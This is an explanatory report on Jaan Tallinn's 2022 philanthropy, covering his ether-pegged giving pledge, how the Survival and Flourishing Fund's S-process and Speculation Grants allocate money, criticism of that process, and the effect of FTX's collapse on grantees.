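# Jaan Tallinn's 2022 Philanthropy Overview: the pledge, the grants and how to check them

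## What Tallinn reported for 2022 and whether it met his pledge

Jaan Tallinn is an Estonian programmer and investor who made his money as a founding engineer of the internet-calling company Skype. He later invested early in the AI companies DeepMind and Anthropic, according to Estonian World's *Estonian tech pioneer Jaan Tallinn named to the TIME100 Philanthropy list* (2026). His giving centres on existential risk, the risk that a catastrophe ends human civilisation or permanently wrecks its prospects, and the danger he is most associated with is advanced AI. In *Jaan Tallinn's 2020 Philanthropy Overview* (2021), he told a reader who asked about longevity research that he had always considered longer human lives less important than "civilisation's life extension", though he was happy to fund both.

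Much of the money moves through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which describes itself as a "virtual fund". SFF collects applications, recruits evaluators and recommends grants, which donors then make. It started in 2019 with about $2 million from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that was passing on Tallinn's donations. According to Estonian World, Tallinn had helped direct about $150 million to more than 300 projects through SFF by 2026.

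*Jaan Tallinn's Philanthropic Pledge* (2020) announced a web page with Tallinn's philanthropic policies and a commitment for the years 2020 to 2024. Each year he would make "endpoint grants", roughly grants to organisations that do the work themselves, worth at least 20,000 times that year's lowest price of ether (ETH), the currency of the Ethereum network. On 14 May 2023 he reported that he had made $23M of endpoint grants for 2022, or $22.9M after administrative costs, exceeding his commitment of $19.9M.

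### Checking the sum

The pledge is a single multiplication:

commitment for a year = 20,000 × lowest ETH price in that year

Tallinn put the lowest price of 2022 at $993.64, which made his pledge 20,000 × $993.64 = $19,872,800. He rounded this to $19.9M. The lower of his two totals, $22.9M, exceeds the pledge by about $3.0M, or 15%. So on his own figures he met the pledge, whether or not administrative costs count.

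Tallinn gave "the minimum price of ETH" as $993.64 but did not say which exchange it came from or whether it was the lowest trade or the lowest daily closing price. Prices differ slightly between exchanges, and the lowest trade of a year is usually lower than the lowest daily closing price.

The verdict is the same whether $993.64 is a daily close or the lowest trade. Dividing $22.9M by 20,000 gives $1,145, so Tallinn would have missed the pledge only if ether's lowest price in 2022 had been above $1,145. If $993.64 is a daily close, using the lowest trade on the same exchange could not raise the commitment, since no day closes below its lowest trade. If it is the lowest trade, the lowest close would have to be at least 15% higher to change the result. A reader can check this by finding one closing price under $1,145 in any daily price history for 2022.

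The grant total is the less certain number. Tallinn compiled it himself, and in a comment under the report he said he had just spent several days combining and cleaning up his philanthropy data in pandas, a Python data-handling library. Totals compiled this way can easily include a duplicate or a grant booked to the wrong year. But such errors would have to add up to more than $3.0M, about 13% of what he reported, to change the result.

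### What the lowest-price rule does

Tallinn fixed his pledge in ether, an unusual choice for a charitable pledge, probably because his own wealth was in cryptocurrency. *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity* (Kahn, 2020) reported that he had made a gift to the London company Faculty AI in bitcoin and ether. Tallinn explained that he kept most of his personal wealth in that form, and that converting it to cash first would have meant a capital gains tax bill and a smaller gift. A pledge in dollars could have become unaffordable after a crash in cryptocurrency prices or trivial after a boom, whereas a pledge in ether follows what he can afford, to the extent that his holdings move with the price of ether.

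Using the lowest price of the year favours the donor. If Tallinn sets aside 20,000 ETH on 1 January, those coins will cover the commitment whenever he sells them that year, ignoring taxes and fees, because the price is never below the year's minimum. The commitment also can't grow during the year, since a new low reduces it and a rally leaves it unchanged. Tallinn therefore knows from the first day the most he could owe.

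For the organisations hoping for grants, the same rule works the other way round. Every $100 off the year's lowest price takes $2M off the amount that Tallinn has promised to give, even if the price recovers within a week. Recipients gain nothing from a price spike until the following year, and then only if the higher price lasts. They cannot know the size of the floor until the year is over. The risk of a price fall, as far as the promise goes, sits with them. (The promise is also to give a total. No particular organisation can claim a share of it.)

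In his report on 2021, posted on 28 April 2022, Tallinn wrote that if the ETH price held, the evaluation process of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) alone could not handle the amount involved, presumably his coming commitment. SFF's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* put the two rounds of 2021 at $9.756M and $9.609M, about $19.4M together, so he evidently expected to owe a good deal more than that. The price then fell, and his commitment for 2022 came out at $19.9M, close to what SFF had distributed the year before.

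This supports a less generous reading of the 2022 result. The $23M he gave would have fallen short under any rule that used a price above $1,150, whether the price on 1 January, the average over the year or the price in the week he wrote that remark. At $2,000 per ether, the commitment would have been $40M. Tallinn had announced the lowest-price rule two years earlier, so it was not improper for him to rely on it. Still, he "exceeded the commitment by 15%" in a year when the commitment had dropped well below what he was preparing for in April.

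### What counts as an endpoint grant

The pledge counts only endpoint grants, meaning money that reaches the organisation doing the work. If it counted all donations, $1M that Tallinn gave to a fund could be counted again when the fund gave it to a research group. He could also meet the pledge by putting money in a fund that pays nothing out for years.

In practice the line is blurry, and Tallinn's report on 2021 shows how he dealt with it. He had made $22M of endpoint grants that year against a commitment of $14.4M. He noted that this included $1.9M to organisations that re-grant, among them the Long-Term Future Fund and Impetus Grants, and that some of the $1.9M probably should not count. He did not work out how much, because he was "comfortably above" the commitment either way. That is correct, since excluding the full $1.9M would still leave $20.1M, about $5.7M above the commitment.

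Re-granted money is harder to dismiss for 2022. Subtracting $1.9M from that year's $22.9M would leave $21.0M, only about $1.1M more than he pledged. If more than $3.0M had been re-granted, the pledge would have been in doubt. A check of the 2022 grants therefore needs to cover what kind of organisation each recipient is as well as the amounts.

Tallinn also wrote in his 2021 report that its numbers left out an "ongoing substantial charitable project", which he might report retroactively the next year or in 2024. He thought this likely if the ETH price held. None of his annual posts for 2022, 2023 or 2024 mentions the project. Perhaps he no longer needed to count it, since the price did not hold and he met each later commitment without announcing a retroactive addition. Or he may have included the project in a later total under its own name, without identifying it as the one he had left out.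 That would matter most for 2022, when he met his commitment by the smallest margin, because money spent in 2021 should not count toward a commitment for 2022. Nothing in the 2022 post suggests that he included it, and he described the $23M as grants he made in 2022.

### The five-year record

Each spring, Tallinn published a short post on the year before. For 2020, he reported $4.3M of endpoint grants and said that this beat his minimum "by about 2x", but he gave neither the minimum nor the price used to calculate it. The table therefore estimates that year's commitment as half of $4.3M. *Jaan Tallinn's 2023 Philanthropy Overview* (2024) reports $44M for 2023, or $43.2M after software development and administration. *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* (2025) reports $51M for the last year of the pledge and lists a further $2.0M of overhead and software separately. The table uses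 the figure without overhead wherever he provided one.

| Year | Lowest ETH price | Commitment | Endpoint grants reported | Grants as a multiple of commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | not stated | about $2.1M (estimate) | $4.3M | about 2 |
| 2021 | $718.11 | $14.4M | $22M | 1.5 |
| 2022 | $993.64 | $19.9M | $22.9M | 1.15 |
| 2023 | $1,190.03 | $23.8M | $43.2M | 1.8 |
| 2024 | $2,100.00 | $42.0M | $51M | 1.2 |

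He met the commitment in all five years. Over that period he reported about $143M of endpoint grants against commitments of roughly $102M. He exceeded his commitment by the smallest percentage in 2022, slightly less than in 2024.

The table also shows how the ether peg changed the pledge's dollar value from year to year. Tallinn promised 20,000 ETH for each year, but the value of that amount rose about twentyfold, from around $2M in 2020 to $42M in 2024. Someone reading the pledge when he made it would have had little reason to expect a commitment of $42M. The lowest-price rule keeps a rally within a year from raising that year's commitment, but the peg still passed on to recipients a large part of ether's rise over the five years. A fixed promise of $2M a year would have totaled $10M.

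Tallinn's giving did not follow the formula closely, which suggests that the pledge was a minimum rather than a budget. Between 2022 and 2023, the commitment rose by a fifth while the grants nearly doubled. The next year, the commitment rose by more than three quarters and the grants by less than a fifth.

### Since the pledge ended

The pledge ran through 2024. In his post on that year, Tallinn wrote that his philanthropy would continue. He had already made over $4M of endpoint grants in the first quarter of 2025 and pledged at least $10M to SFF's 2025 round, but he did not announce a new multi-year formula. A commenter asked whether he had an end-game plan for his giving, given how soon he expects powerful AI. Tallinn replied that he had no plan, because his timelines were quite uncertain and, even if he knew that money would stop mattering in two years, it was not obvious what to spend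 it on.

The 2025 round turned out much larger than $10M. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended $34.33M with Tallinn as the only funder, according to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. This figure is not directly comparable with the annual totals above. About $9.7M of it was in matching pledges, which pay out only if the recipient raises money from other donors. Tallinn called these an experiment to get applicants to fundraise more widely, because SFF money was becoming "ridiculously contested". The remaining $24.6M carried no such condition, though SFF warned that some recommendations might never become grants for logistical reasons. Some of the $24.6M had already been paid as advances, so adding it to the $4M from the first quarter could count the same grants twice.

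Tallinn's giving is even harder to calculate for 2026. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) planned to distribute $20M to $40M across all its rounds that year and named Tallinn as the funder. It later announced that the main round alone came to $63.64M. A second funder, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, contributed to many of the grants. Where both men contributed to a grant, SFF lists two amounts, so readers can separate out Tallinn's part. Outside the rounds, Tallinn has committed at least $5M to a prize for getting leading AI companies to inspect one another's security before they deploy new systems, and another $5M if other funders also contribute.

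Tallinn's last annual post appears to be the one for 2024, and he seems not to have published a 2025 figure comparable with the five in the table. The nearest substitute is SFF's announcements, which cover only his giving through SFF.

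## How the Survival and Flourishing Fund chose the grants

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) ran two grant rounds for Tallinn in 2022, which it says distributed $8.063M and $10M. Much of his giving that year therefore went through one procedure, which SFF calls the S-process, short for "simulation process". Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion forum LessWrong and helped build the S-process, told Austin Chen in *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects* that rich people who want to give money away usually have to hire someone and trust that person with much of their fortune. In the S-process, a donor first sees which grants would result from trusting each of several advisers, then decides how much to give.

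### From application to grant

SFF passes applications to a panel of evaluators, whom it calls Recommenders. As the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2022) explained when it announced its 2022-H1 results, each Recommender gives each application a marginal value function, which is a curve showing how much good the next dollar would do, given how much the applicant has already received. The curves normally slope downwards, since a group's first $50,000 usually matters more than its tenth $50,000. The Recommenders then discuss the applications and revise their curves.

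The Funder, who supplies the money, also draws a curve for each Recommender. The curve shows how much he values letting that Recommender direct the next dollar, given how many they have already directed.

Software then simulates distributing the budget in small steps. At each step, the Recommender whom the Funder most wants to defer to gives a small amount to the applicant whose next dollar that Recommender values most. All the Recommenders then value that applicant's next dollar a little less, no matter who gave the money. The Funder can rerun the simulation with a different budget or different levels of trust in the Recommenders. In 2022 he could also adjust the final amounts by hand.

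### An invented example

Suppose a Funder has $60,000 and the software allocates it in six steps of $10,000. Two Recommenders, Priya and Tom, have scored three applicants. The numbers below are the values they assigned to each successive $10,000.

| | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priya | 20, 18, 16, 14 | 14, 13, 12, 11, 10 | 0 |
| Tom | 0 | 14, 13, 12, 11, 10 | 16, 10, 4 |

The Funder values their judgement equally, so they take turns.

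| Step | Turn | Gives $10,000 to | Next best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Priya | Alder (20) | Birch (14) |
| 2 | Tom | Cedar (16) | Birch (14) |
| 3 | Priya | Alder (18) | Birch (14) |
| 4 | Tom | Birch (14) | Cedar (10) |
| 5 | Priya | Alder (16) | Birch (13) |
| 6 | Tom | Birch (13) | Cedar (10) |

Alder gets $30,000, Birch $20,000 and Cedar $10,000. Alder gets the most money even though Tom thinks it is worthless, because Priya always has something she likes better than Birch. If the software averaged the two sets of scores instead, Birch would get $50,000, Alder $10,000 and Cedar nothing.

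Averaging would also wrongly treat Priya's 20 and Tom's 16 as points on the same scale. In the S-process, Tom could double all his scores without changing the grants, because the software only compares his scores with each other.

The Funder's trust in each Recommender greatly affects the grants. If he gave Tom four of the six turns, Birch would get $30,000 and Alder $20,000, even though neither Recommender's opinion of them had changed.

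Recommenders can also bluff. If two of them have the same favourite, one can hide his interest, let the other fund it and spend his own share on his second choice. Habryka told Chen that this is one reason for the Funder to go last, because he can then read the Recommenders' reasoning and check whether anyone is gaming the system.

### The two rounds of 2022

Five Recommenders took part in 2022-H1 and six in 2022-H2, and Tallinn was the only Funder in both rounds. SFF names only the Recommenders who agree to be named. *SFF-2022-H2 S-Process Recommendations* (2022) lists Nick Hay, Alyssa Vance and Scott Garrabrant. The other three Recommenders for that round's $10M of grants are anonymous.

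Tallinn did not have to follow the result. SFF's rules let a Funder make grants that the process did not endorse and talk to the Recommenders outside it as much as he likes. Both announcements give only one final amount per grant, so readers cannot separate what the software calculated from any changes Tallinn made. The rules also let Recommenders publish their own curves, provided they protect colleagues who want anonymity. Even with every Recommender's curves, an outsider could not reproduce the grants, because the calculation also needs Tallinn's.

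SFF warns that the grants do not represent the panel's average opinion, since the design favours anything that at least one Recommender is excited about. A Recommender who objects strongly can publicly disendorse a grant, which SFF then marks with an asterisk. Only one of the 60 grants on the two lists has an asterisk, $100,000 to the Earth Law Center in 2022-H1. Having so few asterisks is weak evidence that the Recommenders agreed, because a Recommender could think a grant was a waste of money but see no reason to object in public.

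### What a Recommender saw in 2021

The most detailed first-hand account from close to 2022 is by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who was one of six Recommenders in 2021-H2, the last round before that year. He served again three years later and compared the two experiences in *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round* (2024).

According to Mowshowitz, in 2021 Tallinn listed people he thought would be good at the job, then picked the panel using some rules of thumb and some randomness. He wanted a variety of views and a mix of new and returning members. The panel met three times, for hours each time, with an optional extra meeting. Between meetings, the Recommenders read applications, interviewed some applicants and adjusted their curves. They could also assign value to an imaginary applicant called "hold", which meant returning money to the funders for a later round. When the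 funders divided the budget, the Recommender with the most influence directed about twice as much as the one with the least, not counting the returned money.

Mowshowitz thought his colleagues were honest and hard-working but was uneasy about how little they knew. Usually one person investigated an applicant for a few hours at most, and some applicants weren't investigated at all. He thought the panel had remarkably little basis for several six- or seven-figure grants. The panel relied on its members' existing impressions, which helped applicants they knew. Most of the $9.6M went to organisations that openly identified with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources.

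He also wrote advice for applicants on getting more money, which was to apply in the first place, ask for a lot, have a credible plan for spending it, describe their impact in a way that fits a familiar category, know insiders (though not so well that they have to abstain), and avoid anything that looks risky or makes people uncomfortable.

The advice to ask for a lot follows from the arithmetic. In 2021 a Recommender set three things for each applicant: the value of the first dollar, the point at which further dollars became useless, and how the curve bent in between. The default was a straight line. Suppose one Recommender alone funds an applicant, the first dollar is worth *v*, the money becomes useless at *M* dollars, and the Recommender's budget runs out when the best remaining use of a dollar is worth *c*. Then

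grant = *M* × (1 − *c*/*v*)

The grant is proportional to *M*, so an applicant that persuades a Recommender it could use twice as much gets twice as much. If *c* is half of *v*, an applicant that can use $200,000 gets only $100,000. A Recommender who wants it to have the full $200,000 has to enter $400,000 or bend the curve artificially. Mowshowitz thought both were distortions.

His other main worry was that the process could fund harmful projects. The software didn't distinguish between a Recommender who thought a project was mediocre and one who thought it was dangerous, and a single enthusiast could fund it either way. In practice, several applicants that someone had been ready to fund got nothing after others argued that they would do harm. Mowshowitz suggested letting Recommenders enter negative values, so that everyone could see the objection.

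At first, any Recommender on the 2021 panel could keep a grant off SFF's public list by objecting to it, though Tallinn would still make the grant. The panel voted unanimously to give up that power, partly because staying silent would have looked like endorsement. The asterisk in the 2022 announcements is better for anyone checking the records, because the grant stays on the list with the objection noted next to it.

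Most of his account probably holds for 2022. The structure was the same, with two rounds a year, panels of five or six, and similar sums. Money was plentiful in 2021, and any one of the Recommenders, given the whole budget, would have returned a good part of it. Tallinn's remark in April 2022 about the limits of SFF's capacity suggests that money was still plentiful then.

The 2022 lists also illustrate how much the grants depend on who is on the panel. In 2021 Mowshowitz declined to fund PrivateARPA, a research funding venture, and the Laboratory for Social Minds at Carnegie Mellon University. He later suspected that he had been wrong about PrivateARPA. Both organizations are on the 2022 lists, the Laboratory in the first round and PrivateARPA, as PARPA, Inc., in the second.

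### How the process had changed by 2024

When Mowshowitz returned in 2024, he found more good applicants than the money could fund. The 12 Recommenders, six in a main track and three each in tracks devoted to fairness and freedom, had well over 100 applications to assess in about the same time as before. He read most of them once and moved on. He trusted his judgement most when he had one signal that was hard to fake, such as a person he knew vouching for the project. He agreed that this favoured insiders over outsiders ("Oh, hell yes") and had no solution.

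By then, SFF had replaced the three settings with curves made of several straight segments. A Recommender could now say that an applicant should get its first $100,000 urgently and little after that. This fixed much of the problem with large requests, but applicants had meanwhile followed his published advice, and many asked for far more than they had ever spent. He went through the list again to mark down requests that looked inflated. It is unclear whether SFF made the change before or after the 2022 rounds, so the old incentive to ask for too much may have inflated some of those grants.

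By 2024, an applicant normally needed at least $10,000 in Speculation Grants before the main panel would consider its application. These are faster grants that individuals with a budget from SFF can approve. In 2022, only 15 of the 60 listed grants went to applicants that had received a Speculation Grant, so it cannot have been a requirement then.

### The criticism of 2026 and how much of it fits 2022

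*SFF is very suboptimal* (2026), by a Recommender in that year's main round, is the harshest insider account. Its author likes the basic idea of the S-process but thinks SFF carries it out badly.

SFF had told Recommenders to expect 30 hours of work, but the compulsory tasks took much longer. In one task, Recommenders had an hour to glance at 150 to 200 applications and score their interest in each, or about 20 seconds per application. The software was full of bugs and sometimes deleted people's edits. Applications were so long that the author thinks he read none of them in full. Applicants waited five months after the deadline for a decision, and SFF held only one round a year. Chen, an applicant, called the application the most complicated he had ever seen, although one commenter used to the 100-page forms of the US National Institutes of Health found it easy by comparison.

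The author guessed that SFF's grants do more than half as much good as a better system could do with the same budget, but he gave no calculation. As an example of how the curves go wrong, he said an experienced Recommender had entered curves in which no applicant could use money beyond $1.7M, and changed them after the author objected. A Recommender from the round endorsed the whole critique, adding that he might be the person in question and that the figure had made more sense in context.

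Ethan Ashkie, who runs Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), the company behind SFF, replied in the comments. He said that Recommenders had to skim all of the roughly 200 proposals, up from about 120 in 2025, but only had to form opinions on 50 and could divide up the closer reading. SFC's edit log showed four damaged notes, which he offered to restore, and he conceded that SFC does not consistently produce bug-free software. Applicants in a hurry could get Speculation Grants, and SFF had approved over $8M of these in April and May. He argued that a shorter form would bring in more careless applications, which would compete for attention with the careful ones.

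These answers are reasonable on workload and speed, but they do not address the more serious complaint that Recommenders often do not understand what their curves imply. Habryka made other complaints to Chen, including that SFF had stopped Speculation Grants to advocacy groups that were relying on them. His criticisms should be treated with some caution because he was planning a rival system at the time, though he also said he was proud of what he had built with SFF.

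Much of the critique does not apply to 2022. SFF still ran two rounds a year then, so an applicant that missed a deadline did not have to wait a year for the next one. Matching pledges, which the critique says most Recommenders did not understand, began in 2025. The restrictions on advocacy groups are newer still, and Ashkie did not join SFC until 2023.

The problem with the curves, however, comes from the method itself. Recommenders in 2022 also had to turn vague judgements into numbers that set the size of grants, using an app that SFF described in both announcements as still in development. The lack of institutional memory probably applies as well, because panels changed from round to round and nobody on them had the job of following an applicant from one year to the next. If a 2022 grant looks oddly large or small, a badly drawn curve is as plausible an explanation as a considered judgement.

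### The process in 2026

The S-process's 2026 main round came to $63.64M, about three and a half times the total for both 2022 rounds. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had estimated $14M to $28M for the 2026 round.

Dustin Moskovitz's money accounts for only part of the difference. The grants in SFF's table add up to roughly $29M from Moskovitz and $34M from Tallinn, so Tallinn's share alone exceeded the top of the estimate. Their shares of individual grants often differ widely. Dovetail, for instance, is due to receive $19,000 from Tallinn and $1M from Moskovitz.

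## Urgent grants and the collapse of FTX

A Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) round takes months from application to payment, which can be too slow for an organisation with salaries to pay. In 2022 SFF introduced Speculation Grants to avoid that wait. SFF and Tallinn chose about 20 volunteers, now called Speculators, and gave them budgets totalling about $4M, according to SFF's *Ongoing Speculation Grant Announcement*.

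Under the timetable in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H1 Grant Round Application Announcement*, an applicant that asked for early money by 21 February could usually expect a decision by 7 March and payment by 7 April, whereas the round itself would pay out by the end of June. Each Speculator could give an applicant at most $200,000. Applicants still had to submit the full application, because the panel would judge the grant afterwards.

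### One volunteer's $200,000

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, was one of the volunteers. On 20 January 2022 he told readers of his blog, in *Win a Scott Aaronson Speculation Grant!*, that he had $200,000 to give away and invited them to suggest charities within a week, in as little as a paragraph. He would commit part of his budget to a suggestion he liked, provided that the charity then applied to SFF, nothing disqualifying turned up and no other Speculator funded it first.

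SFF's rules limited him to registered charities in the US or UK, so he could not fund individuals or political advocacy groups. He wanted to fund small, little-known charities and mentioned maths and science teaching for gifted teenagers, endangered species, and neglected work on climate change and pandemics. He did not plan to fund work on AI risk because other Speculators were already covering it.

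SFF's list of 24 early grants includes at least seven for maths and science education, totalling $180,000. Most of these are probably Aaronson's. One was $30,000 to AddisCoder, which teaches programming to Ethiopian secondary-school students. The panel later recommended only $5,000 each for AddisCoder and the Maine School of Science and Mathematics, and the other five charities do not appear on its list. SFF warns that Speculation Grants are individual choices and may not match its long-term aims.

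### The deduction rule

An early grant counts against whatever the round later recommends. If an organisation has already received $Y and the round recommends a total of $Z, then, as the Survival and Flourishing Fund explains in *SFF's Speculation Grants Program* (2025),

further payment = max(0, *Z* − *Y*)

The organisation therefore ends up with whichever of the two amounts is larger. The Center for Election Science received $50,000 early in the second round of 2022, and the panel recommended $437,000, so its further payment was $387,000. AddisCoder already had $30,000 when the panel recommended $5,000, so it kept the $30,000 and received no further payment. Months later, Aaronson (2022) confirmed in *WINNERS of the Scott Aaronson Grant for Advanced Precollege STEM Education!* that AddisCoder had received $30,000.

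SFF's tables print the panel's recommendation first and the early grant in brackets, which matters when adding up the grants. AddisCoder's entry, for example, begins with the panel's $5,000. Across both 2022 rounds, the panels recommended more than the early grant for eight of the 15 marked entries, the same amount for one and less for six. In total, the early money exceeded the recommendations by only about $139,000.

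A larger sum is missing from the first round's table. The 24 early grants total $1.705M, of which $735,000 went to organisations in that table. The other $970,000 went to 11 organisations that are not in it, including $250,000 to Silent Cry and $190,000 to the Effective Institutions Project. The panel probably recommended nothing for these 11, in which case they kept their early grants and SFF had no recommendation to publish.

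The second round's table lists PARPA, one of the 11, with $200,000 and no early grant, although it had already received $110,000. SFF does not carry deductions over to later rounds, so PARPA probably received $310,000 in all.

### How a Speculator's budget changes

SFF adjusts each Speculator's budget according to what the next panel thinks of their grants. In SFF's example, a Speculator called Alice starts with $200,000 and recommends a $50,000 grant, which leaves her with $150,000. At the next round, software uses the Recommenders' curves to compare her grant with the best dollar that Tallinn gives in the round. Suppose it values her $50,000 at $33,000 of those best dollars. If Tallinn has chosen to pay three times the value of all the Speculation Grants, Alice gets $99,000 of new budget:

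$200,000 − $50,000 + (3 × $33,000) = $249,000

Alice only gets to recommend more grants and never receives this money. If she is also a Recommender, SFF leaves her own curves out of the calculation.

With a multiple of three, Alice's budget grows if the panel values her grant at more than a third of its cost. But Tallinn fixes the total for the settlement, and the Speculators divide it in proportion to the value of their grants, so one Speculator's success reduces everyone else's share. The whole scheme grows if Tallinn's total exceeds what they have granted and shrinks if it falls short.

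When the Survival and Flourishing Fund advertised Speculation Grants on the EA Forum, the main discussion site for effective altruists, a commenter pointed out that the scheme could reward funding harmful projects. If a grant's value cannot fall below zero, a Speculator who wants a bigger budget loses no more by funding a project that ends in disaster than by funding a useless one. That Speculator might therefore back a project with a 10% chance of looking far better than all the other Speculation Grants combined, even if the risk of disaster makes it harmful on average.

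The arithmetic supports the commenter's point. If 24 grants are equally large and good, each earns about 4% of the settlement. A grant that turns out vastly better than the rest sets the standard for the best dollar, which shrinks the values of the others, so that grant takes nearly the whole settlement. A 10% chance of that is worth nearly 10% of the settlement, more than twice what a sound grant earns. The temptation to take such a chance is strongest when every other Speculator has turned the project down, because then nobody shares the winnings, but their refusals are also a good reason to think the project is a mistake.

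Nobody replied to the objection, but SFF's description of the scheme contains a partial answer. SFF says a grant the panel rates badly can damage the reputations of both the Speculator and the recipient. SFF also reserves the right to change the settlement if it causes problems. Neither safeguard is as direct as allowing negative values, which Mowshowitz suggested for the S-process itself.

### What FTX's grantees lost

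For most of 2022, the FTX Future Fund was a bigger new source of money for this kind of work than Tallinn. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, founded by Sam Bankman-Fried, publicly launched the fund in late February. By mid-June the fund had made 262 grants and investments totalling about $132M, including about $20M for AI, and it expected to make about $25M more soon, according to a public update by the FTX Future Fund (2022). The $132M was almost six times what Tallinn gave in the whole year.

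The Future Fund had its own version of SFF's Speculators. It gave more than 100 people budgets of between $100,000 and a few million dollars, and usually approved their choices within 72 hours. It set aside over $100M for them, compared with $4M for SFF's scheme.

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November (*EA and LW Forums Weekly Summary*, 2022), the day after the Future Fund's staff resigned. In *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned*, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues (2022) wrote that they could no longer process grants and that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its commitments.

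In *What the collapse of FTX means for effective altruism*, Burja puts the Future Fund's 2022 commitments at over $160M. In *FTX bankruptcy puts charitable donations in doubt*, Gamboa (2022) reports that the FTX Foundation and related nonprofits said they had donated $190M, a figure that covers more than the Future Fund. Neither figure separates what the Future Fund had paid from what it still owed, which is the amount grantees lost directly.

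Some grantees had planned around money that never arrived. Others had received theirs but worried that FTX's creditors would demand it back, or felt that it rightfully belonged to the exchange's customers. Writing on the EA Forum in 2022, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky urged people not to hurt themselves by returning money for work they had already done.

The Future Fund also backed at least four organisations on SFF's 2022 lists. Its update lists a $1M investment in Manifold Markets, $200,000 for the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute and up to $250,000 for AI Impacts. *How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI* adds $1.25M for the Alignment Research Center.

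### Tallinn's response

Tallinn responded by doubling the Speculators' budgets. SFF soon put their combined budget at about $10M, "up from $4MM initially", and there were still about 20 Speculators.

Doubling $4M gives only $8M, and SFF did not explain the rest. The budgets had most likely already grown through the settlement after the first round of 2022. If they stood at about $5M in November, doubling them gives $10M. Speculators had spent about $1.7M of the original $4M by the end of that round, so Tallinn would have had to put back roughly $2.7M, about 1.6 times what they had spent, ignoring their grants in the second round. This is plausible, since Alice gets back almost twice what she spent in SFF's example.

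It is less clear whether the increase was new money. A commenter on the announcement understood it as an advance on the next round's money, with no increase in the round itself. SFF does not seem to have confirmed this explicitly, but the deduction rule has that effect whenever the panel later recommends at least as much as the early grant.

For the next round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023) marks 11 Speculation Grants, worth $2.17M in total. In ten of the 11 cases, the panel recommended at least as much as the organisation had already received. The exception was the Centre for the Governance of AI, which had already received $315,000 when the panel recommended $116,000. So $199,000 of the $2.17M was additional funding, and the rest was an advance on the recommended grants. When SFF added up its following round, it likewise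 counted early grants as extra funding only where they exceeded the recommendation (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023).

The commenter was therefore mostly right about the early grants, at least those on the list. Early grants to organisations that the panel recommended nothing for would be new money, and those apparently made up more than half the total in the first round of 2022.

The prediction about the round itself was less accurate. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2023-H1 Grant Round Application Announcement* estimated that the round would distribute about $10M, the same as the previous one, but the recommendations came to about $20.5M. Tallinn now had a co-funder, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI and other technologies. SFF's table does not show how much each funder gave, as a commenter noted under Austin's post *Survival and Flourishing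 Fund's 2023 H1 recs* (2023). The increase could have come from either of them, for reasons unrelated to FTX.

For an organisation that the panel was going to fund anyway, Tallinn's response affected when the money arrived more than how much it received. The timing was still valuable to anyone who had been counting on a December payment from FTX.

### Open Philanthropy's call

Open Philanthropy, a much larger grantmaker funded mainly by Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, posted *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees impacted by recent events* on 16 November 2022. This call, by contrast, was specifically for people whom the collapse had hurt and whose work fell under biosecurity, AI risk or building the effective altruism community. They could apply if FTX had not paid them, or if it had and they wanted to set the money aside for creditors. The form was short, and applicants could attach what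 they had originally sent to the Future Fund.

Open Philanthropy did not promise to replace the lost grants. It planned to judge applications by its usual standard, which it was raising, while giving some weight to the benefits of continuity. It expected to reject some applications, possibly a sizeable fraction. It also declined to insure grantees against having to return money to FTX's creditors.

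Open Philanthropy's own available assets also lost almost half their value during 2022, according to Berger's *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*. Berger lists the programme for FTX grantees among the year's grantmaking but gives no total. Five months after the call, a commenter asked how much the programme had granted, apparently without getting an answer. Without a total, the two rescues can't be compared by size.

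### Which year the emergency grants belong to

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) does not date individual Speculation Grants in its tables, but its timetables show roughly when it meant to pay them. Its *SFF-2022-H2 Grant Round Application Announcement* gives the autumn date.

| Round | Entries with a Speculation Grant | Total of those grants | SFF expected to pay most by |
|---|---|---|---|
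| 2022-H1 | 9 | $735,000 | 7 April 2022 |
| 2022-H2 | 6 | $667,000 | 11 October 2022 |
| 2023-H1 | 11 | $2.17M | 14 March 2023 |

Most of the early grants in the two 2022 rounds therefore came before FTX fell, so they cannot have been a response to it. The grants that followed the collapse are in the 2023-H1 row, and most of that money probably went out in 2023. Some may have gone out sooner, since a Speculation Grant can take as little as a week. Open Philanthropy's rescue probably also extended across both years, because it gave itself six weeks or more to answer non-urgent applications.

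If Tallinn gave more in 2022 because of FTX, the increase is more likely to be in the main autumn round. SFF had estimated that this round would distribute about $8M by the end of November, and it distributed $10M. Tallinn may have raised some of the final amounts when he saw how the collapse was affecting applicants. However, SFF gave no reason for the difference, and $2M is a small error compared with those in its later estimates.

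## Who received the money, and how much of the total can be traced

The Survival and Flourishing Fund keeps a running table of the grants it has recommended. The table's 60 entries for 2022 total $18.2M, all from Tallinn.

| Round | Grants | Sum of the current table | Total SFF announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022-H1 | 32 | $8.723M | $8.063M |
| 2022-H2 | 28 | $9.499M | $10M |
| Both | 60 | $18.222M | about $18.1M |

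The listed grants don't add up to the total that the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) announced for either 2022 round. This is odd because the two figures match to the nearest thousand dollars for both 2021 rounds. Part of the difference in the first round comes from five small grants, such as AddisCoder's, which SFF originally listed at the panel's figure. It now lists the larger early grant for each, which adds $135,000 in total. The other $525,000 may be grants that SFF added to the list after calculating its total.

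The $10M figure for the second round is probably rounded. Only one amount has changed since the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) first published that list. SFF originally listed $200,000 for Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, and now lists $150,000, without giving a reason. With the older figure, the round totals $9.549M.

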